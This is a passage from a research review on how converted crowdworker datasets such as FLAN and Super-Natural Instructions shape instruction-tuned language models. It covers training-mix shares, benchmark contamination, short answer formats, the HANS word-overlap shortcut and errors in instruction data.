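Converted datasets have become a small part of the instruction data used to train models. The clearest evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) finetuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on about 939,000 examples. Just under 90,000 of these, nearly 10%, come from FLAN. About 9,000 more come from No Robots and 7,000 from OpenAssistant, two sets of answers that people wrote for AI assistants. Together, the three sources supply about 11% of the examples. If a third of the FLAN examples are crowd-written, converted crowd-written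 text would make up only around 3% of the total.

FLAN's share of the mix is even smaller when measured in tokens. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) later reused the Tülu 3 mix and put its size at 0.64 billion tokens, or about 680 per example. The finished SNLI example above has fewer than 50. If FLAN examples averaged 150 tokens, they would make up about 2% of the mix, and an even smaller share of the answer tokens used to compute the loss, because many FLAN answers are only a word or two long. How much this reduces their influence depends on whether the developer averages the loss over tokens or over examples.

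More surprisingly, FLAN is also used to train base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage called mid-training, between the main pretraining and instruction tuning. It uses 100 billion tokens of selected text, including instruction data added to prepare the model for instruction tuning. FLAN supplies 5.0 billion of those tokens, or 5%. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger share, 16.6%, for the 50-billion-token version of the mid-training mix for the previous model, OLMo 2.

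The original FLAN model trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. The five per cent in Olmo 3 amounts to about twenty times as much FLAN data, which the model processes before instruction tuning begins.

Mid-training can also change what a model learns from each item. Base-model training ordinarily computes the loss on every token. If mid-training does the same with FLAN, the model learns to predict the whole SNLI example, including the caption and "The man is sleeping", so it learns to produce the worker's wording even when the template is not reversed.

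Using converted datasets in mid-training also complicates the usual way to find out what instruction tuning added, which is to compare the tuned model with its base model. Olmo 3's base model was already trained on converted datasets, so a behaviour that both models share could still come from crowdwork. The Olmo team publishes checkpoints from the intermediate stages, and the one taken before mid-training is a better baseline.

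### Benchmark items in FLAN

Researchers use many of FLAN's source datasets as benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. A model that has trained on a test item may remember the answer, which makes its score misleading, a problem known as contamination. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their training data for benchmark items, they found some in FLAN, and they removed matches from the mid-training mix.

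FLAN's designers avoided the problem in their own tests by leaving out whole clusters of tasks. The risk arises when someone else trains on the entire collection and then tests on one of its tasks. Lambert and colleagues, for instance, evaluate Tülu 3 on DROP, which is one of FLAN's datasets. They checked their training data against their benchmarks and removed overlaps. But removing copies of test questions leaves the benchmark's training questions, from which a model can learn that a question starting "How many yards" needs a number. This will help it on the test even if no test question has leaked.

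A match between pretraining data and a test item is also weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining data for word sequences, usually about 13 words long, that also occurred in test items. They found at least one in nearly every DROP and SQuAD 2.0 item. Almost all the matches were in the Wikipedia passages, however, which give the model some background but not the answer to a particular question. Only 5 of 11,153 SQuAD items had both the question and the answer in the pretraining data.

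Short texts cause the opposite problem. The hypothesis "The man is sleeping" has four words, so a 13-word search can find the item only through its caption, which SNLI pairs with several hypotheses. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) instead uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so it can also look for reworded items. The study embedded all two million examples from Olmo 3's main instruction-tuning set, along with 1% of its pretraining and mid-training data.

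Some evidence suggests that training on a benchmark's own training set need not raise scores much, at least in small models. In preparing their Puro-2B recipe, Luo and colleagues compared 39 samples of possible training data. For each sample, they continued training a partly trained model with 0.6 billion parameters on 8.4 billion tokens, raising the sample's share of the data from zero to 80%. FLAN contains training items for six of the fifteen benchmarks they used, yet the model trained on FLAN scored lower on all six than one trained on a good sample of ordinary web text. A model this small may not be able to make much use of the items, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

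### Newer recipes and unpublished ones

FLAN came 36th of the 39 samples in that comparison, averaging 33.0% against 34.5% for the best. The gap is small, but Luo and colleagues did not include FLAN as a separate source in their final recipe, published in August 2026. They did include the whole Tülu 3 mix, including its nearly 90,000 FLAN examples. These can be only a tiny part of training, since the entire mix is less than 0.1% of the 960 billion tokens in the second phase of pretraining. But a developer who decides against a dataset can still end up using it as part of a collection that somebody else assembled.

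Recipes like these are exceptions, since leading AI companies do not publish their training mixtures. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had public data for instruction tuning and later training. Luo and colleagues write that GPT, Claude and Gemini are released without the materials needed to inspect their pretraining, and that the makers of downloadable models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama generally withhold their exact pretraining data. Outsiders can test these models for habits that resemble crowdworkers', but they can't look up whether SNLI was in the training data.

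## What models learn about answer format, length and label sets

Finetuning on converted datasets exposes a model to the same few answers thousands of times. SNLI items have one of three labels, and film reviews have one of two. The model can lower its loss quickly by learning which answers a task allows and stopping once it has given one. Much of the early benefit of instruction tuning seems to come from this rather than from understanding the request better.

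### Definitions with only the labels left

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, finetuned T5-large on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. Each task has a definition, which describes what to do, and some worked examples.

They first removed everything from the task definitions except the possible answers. In one task, the model reads a story with two possible middles and picks the one that makes the story incoherent. The original definition explains this, while the simplified one reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, the simplified definition was blank. Models trained and tested with the simplified definitions scored almost as well as those with the originals, whether they had 10 training items per task or 800.

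Kung and Peng then restored the definitions and made the examples wrong. Each example gave an incorrect answer of the right kind for its task. With up to 50 training items per task, models trained this way did almost as well as models trained with correct examples. At 200 items, correct examples gave a slight advantage. Wrong examples at test time lowered performance, especially in analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", so the finetuned models were making some use of the examples in their prompts.

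Kung and Peng take the two results together as a sign that models can improve without using instructions as people do. However, the models given bare definitions still had two correct examples to work from, and those given wrong examples still had a full definition.

Their comparison with random guessing is harder to explain away. Before finetuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels, and 12.8% of all its answers were correct. Training on a single item per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, but a program that picks a permitted label at random gets 42.6% correct.

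Of the well-formed answers, 47% (12.8 / 27) were correct before finetuning and 44% (43 / 97) after it. The small decline means little, because before finetuning the model may have produced valid labels mostly on easier tasks. But there is no sign that the model got better at choosing between labels. Its overall accuracy rose because it gave a permitted label far more often, and a guess among permitted labels is sometimes correct.

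A large gain on unseen tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions, unless the model also scores higher than guessing among the permitted labels would. Answer format can also distort comparisons between models. T0 scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, worse than guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, it scored 51.3%. Under the same restriction, a model finetuned on ten items per task from Super-Natural Instructions scored 47.1%.

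The result is weaker outside this low-data setting. With 200 items per task, the finetuned model reached 52%, nine points above guessing. LLaMA, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, reached 59.2% after finetuning with the original definitions and 56.6% with the simplified ones. Most of its lead over guessing must come from something other than the label list, possibly the examples or pretraining.

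Alpaca is a version of LLaMA finetuned on varied instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Without further training, its score on free-text tasks, which have no list of answers to guess from, fell from 44.4 with the original definitions to 34.8 with the simplified ones. On classification tasks, it fell by only 3.4 points. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and they note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some extent.

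*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger gain for Llama 2 13B, whose score on MultiNLI rose from 32%, about chance, to 74% after finetuning on FLAN data. Practice on the task itself might explain this gain, since the FLAN collection includes MultiNLI, but learning the three labels can't.

### Templates that ask for something else

A model that has learned to answer "yes" or "no" about a pair of sentences may do so regardless of the instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for a two-label version of RTE, the older NLI dataset. Some templates asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. Others asked whether the text was sports news, or put an unrelated remark about boiling fish flakes between the sentences.

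Models learned from a handful of labelled examples just as fast with the unrelated remarks as with sensible questions. This held for models ranging from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). The labelled examples already show what the task is, so the result is less damning than it sounds.

Without any examples, most of the models were barely better than chance, so the useful evidence is from T0 and its variants, which had seen no NLI data during instruction tuning. T0++, the variant trained on the most datasets, scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a sensible question. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that did what the template asked would have scored 52.7%. But T0++ was also the only model that did significantly better with sensible templates than with every other type. More instruction tuning may have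 made it more sensitive to what it was asked, but not reliably.

The answer words had a larger effect than the question. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. T0 learned much faster from a question about whether the paragraph started with "the", answered with "yes" or "no", than from a sensible question answered with "cat" or "dog". At least part of this preference for "yes" and "no" comes from pretraining, since ALBERT had it without any instruction tuning. Converted datasets, which reuse the same few label words, may also contribute to it in T0.

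Webson and Pavlick doubt that the models understand instructions as people do. They reject the idea that models ignore the template, because some templates, including those with no added text, made learning much slower. A model could still treat the template as a rough cue to give a yes-or-no judgement, which would fit Kung and Peng's results.

### Instructions left out of training

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on only the answers from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and answers, leaving each instruction blank. A language model then compared the answers-only model's replies to new requests with those of a copy trained on the full pairs. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned base model won 2.4% against the same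 copy.

The base model must already have linked requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probabilities it gave to an instruction's own answer and to an answer taken from another instruction. It gave the matching answer a higher probability 80% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. But a base model gives even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question.

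Finetuning on one narrow task also worked to some extent. Models finetuned only on poems or only on school mathematics won about 23% of comparisons. The poetry model answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. The mathematics model tended to end answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, as its training answers did.

These results suggest that a pattern learned from converted datasets does not necessarily spread to every request. Models used the style of their training data mostly on requests that resembled that data. But the hash signs show that a formatting quirk can spread well beyond such requests, and a model finetuned on chess games replied to almost everything with a chess game.

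Hewitt and colleagues even managed without finetuning, by writing three rules that adjusted the base model's next-token probabilities. The rules made the end marker steadily more likely, raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, and discouraged repetition. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing the end-marker rule reduced this to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused, so ending a response at the right point contributes substantially to making it seem helpful.

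Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the main experiment on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

### Why the answers are so short

Researchers built most of the converted datasets to compare programs automatically, and short answers are easiest to score. A common measure is exact match, which gives credit only if the program's answer is the same as the reference. F1 gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the program's words that are in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the program gave, then

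$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference is "30 metres" and the program answers "It is about 30 metres high". The answer is correct and in good English, but its F1 is only 0.5, because $P$ is 2/6 and $R$ is 1, and its exact match score is zero.

Requesters asked for short answers, as on SQuAD's task screen. A reader who wants to know how tall something is doesn't particularly need a two-word reply, so the brevity is an annotation artefact.

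The converted data keeps these answers. According to *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), many answers in Natural Instructions are a label such as "Yes" or "positive", an option letter, or a short name copied from a passage. In FLAN, answer length depends more on the template, because the reversed templates described earlier can have a whole review as the answer.

### Short answers to open-ended requests

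Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, finetuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0's data. They compared both with InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on demonstrations by hired contractors and then on the contractors' preference ratings. On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

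InstructGPT had an advantage here because its training requests came from the same source as the test requests and it had been optimised to please much the same group of raters. A fairer comparison is with the version trained only on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. Raters preferred the FLAN model to this version 29.8% of the time and preferred the T0 model to it 26.8% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did clearly worse even though the converted datasets had roughly 75 times as many examples, but the demonstrations were still closer to the test requests.

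Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also think public datasets lack variety in their inputs. Neither reason is specifically about short answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Both models still beat an unprompted GPT-3, so the converted data helped.

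In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared more datasets by finetuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Each finetuned model answered the 805 mostly open-ended requests in the AlpacaEval test, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than one from an older OpenAI model. The table also gives scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the base model scored 42.3.

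| Training data | Source of the answers | Average answer length | MMLU | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection (sample) | Converted datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Converted datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | Later GPT-3 model | 65 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| OpenAssistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
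| ShareGPT | Mostly chatbots | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Of all the datasets tested, the Flan Collection produced the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the worst on AlpacaEval, which evaluates chat responses. A developer who chose data by multiple-choice scores alone would have picked the worst dataset for chat.

Self-Instruct also has short answers, which a model wrote, and it did almost as badly. Short answers can therefore hurt performance even without crowdwork, and the converted datasets are one of several sources of them.

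GPT-4's judgements probably exaggerate the gap. Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias, though they don't think GPT-4 was merely counting tokens. In one comparison, GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a small model trained partly on chatbot answers than to one nine times its size trained only on human-written data. But people judged more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

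Training on Super-Natural Instructions also damaged LLaMA's reasoning, which a preference for long answers can't explain. On hard problems meant to be solved step by step, its score fell from 39.3 to 4.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost the ability to produce worked solutions because the training data contained few of them. The Flan Collection, which includes some step-by-step reasoning, had no such effect.

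*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models overfit when the answers are short. The paper reports finetuning Llama 2 on three selections from the Flan Collection and Dolly, each with 13,533 examples. Two of the models won 5.1% and 4.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but the third won 36.2%, so data from these sources does not always give poor results. Computing the loss on the instruction as well as the answer roughly doubled the two low scores, though on crowdworked data this has the same side effect as in mid-training.

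### Measurements on newer models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, finetuned ten newer base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. FLAN data lowered scores on most of their benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, which asks for short factual answers and is part of FLAN. Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations, generally raised scores.

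This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' gain on MMLU, but they used 100 times as many examples and an older base model. Harada and colleagues also used FLAN templates that omit the list of permitted answers, so the models had to infer the label set from the training answers.

Length was only a modest predictor of the results. LIMA's examples are about three times as long as Alpaca's, yet LIMA helped less. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the base model, was a better predictor, and data with lower perplexity gave larger gains.

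Finetuning a chat model on short answers can also undo its habit of writing longer replies. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three chat models on question-and-answer pairs with answers of about 30 tokens. The models had averaged about 340 tokens on general instructions before this training, and their replies became much shorter after it. The models whose replies shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy. On questions the original model had answered correctly, the failure rate was below 20% when the new reply stayed within 25% of the original length, and far higher when it was much shorter or much longer. The training pairs were factual material rather than FLAN data, but their answers were about as short as FLAN's.

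A small change in the model's probabilities can make its answers much shorter. If a model had the same chance $p$ of ending its answer at every token, the average answer would have $1/p$ tokens. An average of 340 tokens, about a page, corresponds to a 0.3% chance of stopping at each token, and an average of 30, about a sentence, corresponds to a 3.3% chance. Real models don't stop at random like this, so these figures are only a rough illustration.

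Finetuning can also make answers more uniform in length. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), finetuning shortened a small Llama chat model's answers to trivia questions from an average of 7.1 tokens to 4.7, and reduced the standard deviation from 4.3 to 1.6. Including some short answers in the original model's prompt reduced the average to 5.9 but left the spread as wide as before.

### Is format the point?

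One reply to Kung and Peng is that instruction tuning is supposed to teach the format. The superficial alignment hypothesis, as Shi, Yang and colleagues describe it, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and needs only a little instruction data to produce good answers in the desired style. On this view, developers should welcome a rise in well-formed answers from 27% to 97%. Hewitt and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis well, at least for ordinary requests to models of that size.

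The reply is a good defence of instruction tuning but a poor defence of converted datasets. If instruction tuning mainly teaches style, the style of the training answers matters more, and a dataset made for automatic scoring teaches a style that few users want. The reply also doesn't show that higher scores on unseen tasks prove a model has learned to follow instructions, because a base model may already have that ability and a model that guesses may get the same score without it.

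Mixing in other data removes much of the problem. Wang and colleagues combined their Flan sample and a set of step-by-step reasoning data with Dolly and OpenAssistant. Dolly and OpenAssistant supplied only a fifth of the examples, but the resulting model won 35.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 3.2% with the Flan sample alone, and kept nearly all of the gain on MMLU. A model trained only on OpenAssistant still did much better on AlpacaEval, winning 58.1%.

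## Whether label shortcuts and errors survive instruction tuning

A model finetuned on MultiNLI alone can learn to predict labels from crowdworkers' writing habits. Instruction tuning mixes MultiNLI with dozens or hundreds of other datasets and usually starts from a larger base model, so the resulting model may not rely on those habits.

### What would count as proof

To blame a tuned model's errors on an artefact in its instruction data, researchers need to show that:

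- the cue is in the data the developers used for tuning
- the tuned model follows the cue on items where it points to the wrong answer
- an otherwise equal model, tuned without that data, follows the cue less often

The comparison model is there to rule out pretraining and general weakness as causes. If $F$ is the share of misleading items on which a model gives the answer the cue suggests, the effect of the data is

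$$\Delta = F_{\text{with}} - F_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a tuned model answers "contradiction" for 60% of the entailed hypotheses that contain "sleeping", and the comparison model does so for 55%. The tuning data then accounts for only 5 of the 60 percentage points.

Researchers can also estimate which training examples most influenced a prediction and check those examples for the artefact. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) warns that finding the artefact there is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it.

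A single pair of models is weak evidence too, because chance affects what a model learns in finetuning. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares BERT models that did about equally well on MultiNLI's development set. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one type of item where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer.

A result can meet all these conditions and still be unrelated to crowdwork, because templates and other language models also leave artefacts in instruction data.

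### Word overlap taken for entailment

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether NLI models treat a hypothesis as true just because its words appear in the premise. It distinguished three versions of this shortcut and counted how often each gives the right answer in MultiNLI.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Example where it misleads | MultiNLI pairs that fit | MultiNLI pairs that contradict it |
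|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row of counts includes the rows below it.

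Crowdworkers probably created this regularity, since some seem to have written true hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would encourage a model to learn the shortcuts.

Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the first half. They mostly scored below 10% on the second half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" wrong. Other tests show that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues think MultiNLI did not show clearly enough how that difference affects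 inference.

Mechanical Turk workers who labelled some of the HANS pairs did not make the same mistake. They were right on 77% of the misleading pairs and 75% of the others. The regularity therefore seems to come from how workers write true sentences rather than how they judge pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score hardly changed. Some of the gain came from familiarity with the templates. When the researchers left certain templates out of the added data, BERT improved on some of them but scored 0% on passive sentences with true hypotheses. The added data still contained many passives with false hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating the passive as a sign that the hypothesis was false.

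This evidence comes close to proving that BERT learned the shortcut from MultiNLI. The cue is in the dataset, BERT follows it even where it leads to the wrong label, and changing the training data largely removes the problem. A stricter test would use a comparison model trained on MultiNLI without the artefact, but this one was trained on the original data plus counterexamples. A larger limitation is that BERT is finetuned for a single task, so the result may not hold for an instruction-tuned model.

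The shortcut also appears when models read graphs instead of sentences. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models finetuned on MultiNLI with each sentence replaced by a graph of who did what to whom. These models favoured "entailment" on HANS even more than models trained on the text did, perhaps because the two graphs in a pair share so many parts.

### HANS after instruction tuning

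Instruction data contains few clear examples of the overlap cue. FLAN caps each dataset at 30,000 examples. A random sample of that size from MultiNLI would include about 165 pairs that fit the broadest version of the cue, about 20 that contradict it, and about four that contradict the narrowest version.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) finds that pretrained models resist shortcuts by generalising from the minority of training examples that contradict them, but still rely on the shortcuts when these counterexamples are too rare. FLAN has more counterexamples elsewhere in its mixture, including those in PAWS, a paraphrase dataset whose paired sentences share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Training on the mixture could therefore strengthen or weaken the shortcut.

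HANS scores for T0 and Flan-T5 are hard to find. They would make a useful comparison because both models are finetuned versions of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) points out that only Flan-T5's training included NLI.

The closest substitute uses Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM instruction-tuned on Flan data. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models a prompt with eight MultiNLI examples, followed by a HANS item. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on 300 of the 600 HANS items they used and the right answer on the rest.

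| Model | Training after pretraining | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | None | 98% | 60% |
| Flan-PaLM | Flan data | 100% | 39% |
| code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | None | 92% | 81% |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | Demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 72% | 91% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 97% | 70% |
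| Llama 2 | None | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | Unpublished | 97% | 64% |

PaLM followed the shortcut on 40% of the misleading items and Flan-PaLM on 61%, so $\Delta$ is 21 points. With 300 items, sampling error is about 4 points, though the true uncertainty is larger because the items come from only 15 templates. When the prompt also asked for a grammatical analysis before the answer, the gap shrank to 9 points (45% for PaLM and 54% for Flan-PaLM).

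This is the best available evidence that a crowdworkers' shortcut survives instruction tuning, but it has two weaknesses. The two models differ by the entire Flan collection, so the extra errors could come from any of its datasets or from the tuning procedure. HANS also has no items with little word overlap, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "entailment" would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap.

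Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 by further training code-davinci-002 on different data, and accuracy on the misleading items rose from 81% in the older model to 91% in the newer one. The newer model also answered "entailment" less often where that was correct, so the gain may again reflect a change in the general bias towards one label.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared LLaMA models with their Alpaca versions. They prompted both with MultiNLI examples and tested them on HANS and another adversarial dataset, and ran similar tests for paraphrase and question answering. Both kinds of model were much less affected by shortcuts in the examples than RoBERTa models finetuned on the same datasets, and Alpaca was slightly less affected than LLaMA. The shortcuts were in the prompt, so the experiment does not test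 what a model learns from its tuning data. But it suggests that instruction tuning without converted datasets need not make a model more prone to shortcuts.

A cleaner comparison could use existing methods to test versions of FLAN trained with and without NLI datasets, both on HANS and on non-entailed pairs that share few words. This would show whether the NLI data adds a reliance on word overlap. Each version would need several training runs, given how much the BERT models varied between runs.

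Models can make errors on HANS without instruction tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, which did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with a few. They also pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, and it did no better than chance even with four examples. They left instruction-tuned models for later work.

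### Shortcut tests on chat models

Most later tests cover chat models but not their untuned versions. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Shortcut Suite*, which tests six shortcuts using the HANS items and altered versions of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. The negation test adds a statement that is always true, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis. This leaves the correct label unchanged, but the added "not" may suggest "contradiction", as it does in crowdworkers' hypotheses. Another test repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at various positions.

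The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt. The HANS column covers misleading items whose hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

| Model | Original MultiNLI pairs | Misleading HANS items | Negation added | "Red is red" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 47.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.3% |
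| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 0.8% | 54.6% | 55.4% |

Much of the large accuracy drop in the negation column also occurs when the added text has no negation, so a crowdsourcing artefact may explain only part of it. GPT-4 lost 31 points when the added text contained "not" and 18 when it did not, and Gemini-Pro lost 23 and 20. The comparison is rough because the two tests add text of different lengths in different places. Still, odd extra text seems to account for most of the drop, and a model might reasonably answer "neutral" when the premise never mentions the colour green. Counting how often each model switched to "contradiction" would give better evidence than accuracy.

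With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B was right on every HANS item whose answer was "entailment" and wrong on all the others. On the original pairs, which are evenly split among three labels, it scored 35.6%, barely above the one third it would get by always answering "entailment". Its HANS score is therefore not evidence that it relied on word overlap. LLaMA2-Chat-70B had a nearly identical pattern on HANS but scored 57.8% on the original pairs, so it was not giving the same answer to everything, and word overlap is a more plausible explanation for its HANS results.

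A model's HANS score can also change greatly with the prompt, so a single score reflects both. LLaMA2-Chat-70B was right on 40.7% of the misleading items in the broadest HANS category without examples in the prompt, and on 3.6% with them. Yuan and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts, whereas Mueller and colleagues found that including grammatical analyses in the prompt usually increased it.

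Yuan and colleagues show that chat models make the errors a shortcut would cause, but not that the cue was in the tuning data, which OpenAI and Google have not published for their models. They also did not compare the chat models with untuned ones.

### Hypotheses a model already treats as true

A model might also ignore the premise because it has learned from pretraining that the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this on short statements about named people, places and things. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise at random, so that the premise would no longer support the hypothesis. For example, for the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of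 Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". A manual check found that this removed the entailment in 86.6% of cases.

LLaMA-65B, PaLM and GPT-3.5 were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had already called the hypothesis true (1.9, 2.0 and 2.2 times as likely, respectively). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so their bias can't come from instruction tuning. GPT-3.5's slightly higher ratio may not be due to its tuning, because the model differs from the other two in many other ways. In preliminary tests, Alpaca and Vicuna, which are both finetuned versions of LLaMA, performed much like the base models.

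McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". Models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise used rarer words than the hypothesis. This bias resembles the crowdworkers' habit of writing "animal" for a dog. A model that treats general words as a sign of entailment may have learned to do so from SNLI, ordinary text, or both.

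*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) makes the argument more formally by treating the frequencies of words and their associations in the pretraining text as a prior. This prior can favour a familiar but wrong reading over the one the prompt supports. If a model combined the prior with the evidence in the prompt by Bayes' rule, and the wrong reading were nine times as common in pretraining, the prompt would have to favour the right reading by more than nine to one to make it more probable.

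Pretraining is therefore a plausible alternative to crowdwork as an explanation for models that seem to judge a hypothesis on its own. McKenna and colleagues suggest that it may also have raised the scores of the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier. Pretraining explains less about results on HANS, whose hypotheses concern unnamed doctors and actors and are just as plausible when reversed. A model can't have learned in pretraining whether "the doctor paid the actor". The hypotheses also reuse the premise's words, which leaves little difference in frequency for a model to exploit.

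### Wrong answers in instruction data

A wrong answer in the tuning data is easier to trace than a statistical cue. For Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, the aim was to find out how well automatic methods detect such errors, so they marked errors in three instruction datasets:

- In P3, the data behind T0, they looked through the 20 most suspicious tasks, corrected the errors they found, and inserted similar ones into 20 randomly chosen tasks.
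- In Super-Natural Instructions, they compared each task before and after its final review. At least one answer had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks, and in 17 of these the researchers agreed that at least 90% of the changed answers had been wrong.
- In Alpaca, they compared 300 examples with similar ones from a corrected version and agreed on 146 errors.

They sorted the errors into six types: wrong output, factual or arithmetic mistakes, noise, missing information, requests that need images or a web browser, and broken formatting. Some errors reverse the correct answer. In one item from Super-Natural Instructions, a passage explains how twins can have different fathers, but the answer given to the question of whether they can is "No". Others look like conversion mistakes, such as the answer "1" to a question whose options are A to D.

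The clearest case of an error reappearing in a model involves T0. One of its templates asks whether two questions have the same meaning, "Yes or no?", but the training data mistakenly gave an empty string as the answer every time. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave this template to the published 3-billion-parameter T0, it always returned an empty string. They didn't test an untuned T5 model or a T0 trained on the corrected template, although it would be surprising if either always did the same. The case shows that an error can survive instruction tuning, but this error arose when the data was converted, so it doesn't show that a crowdworker's error survived.

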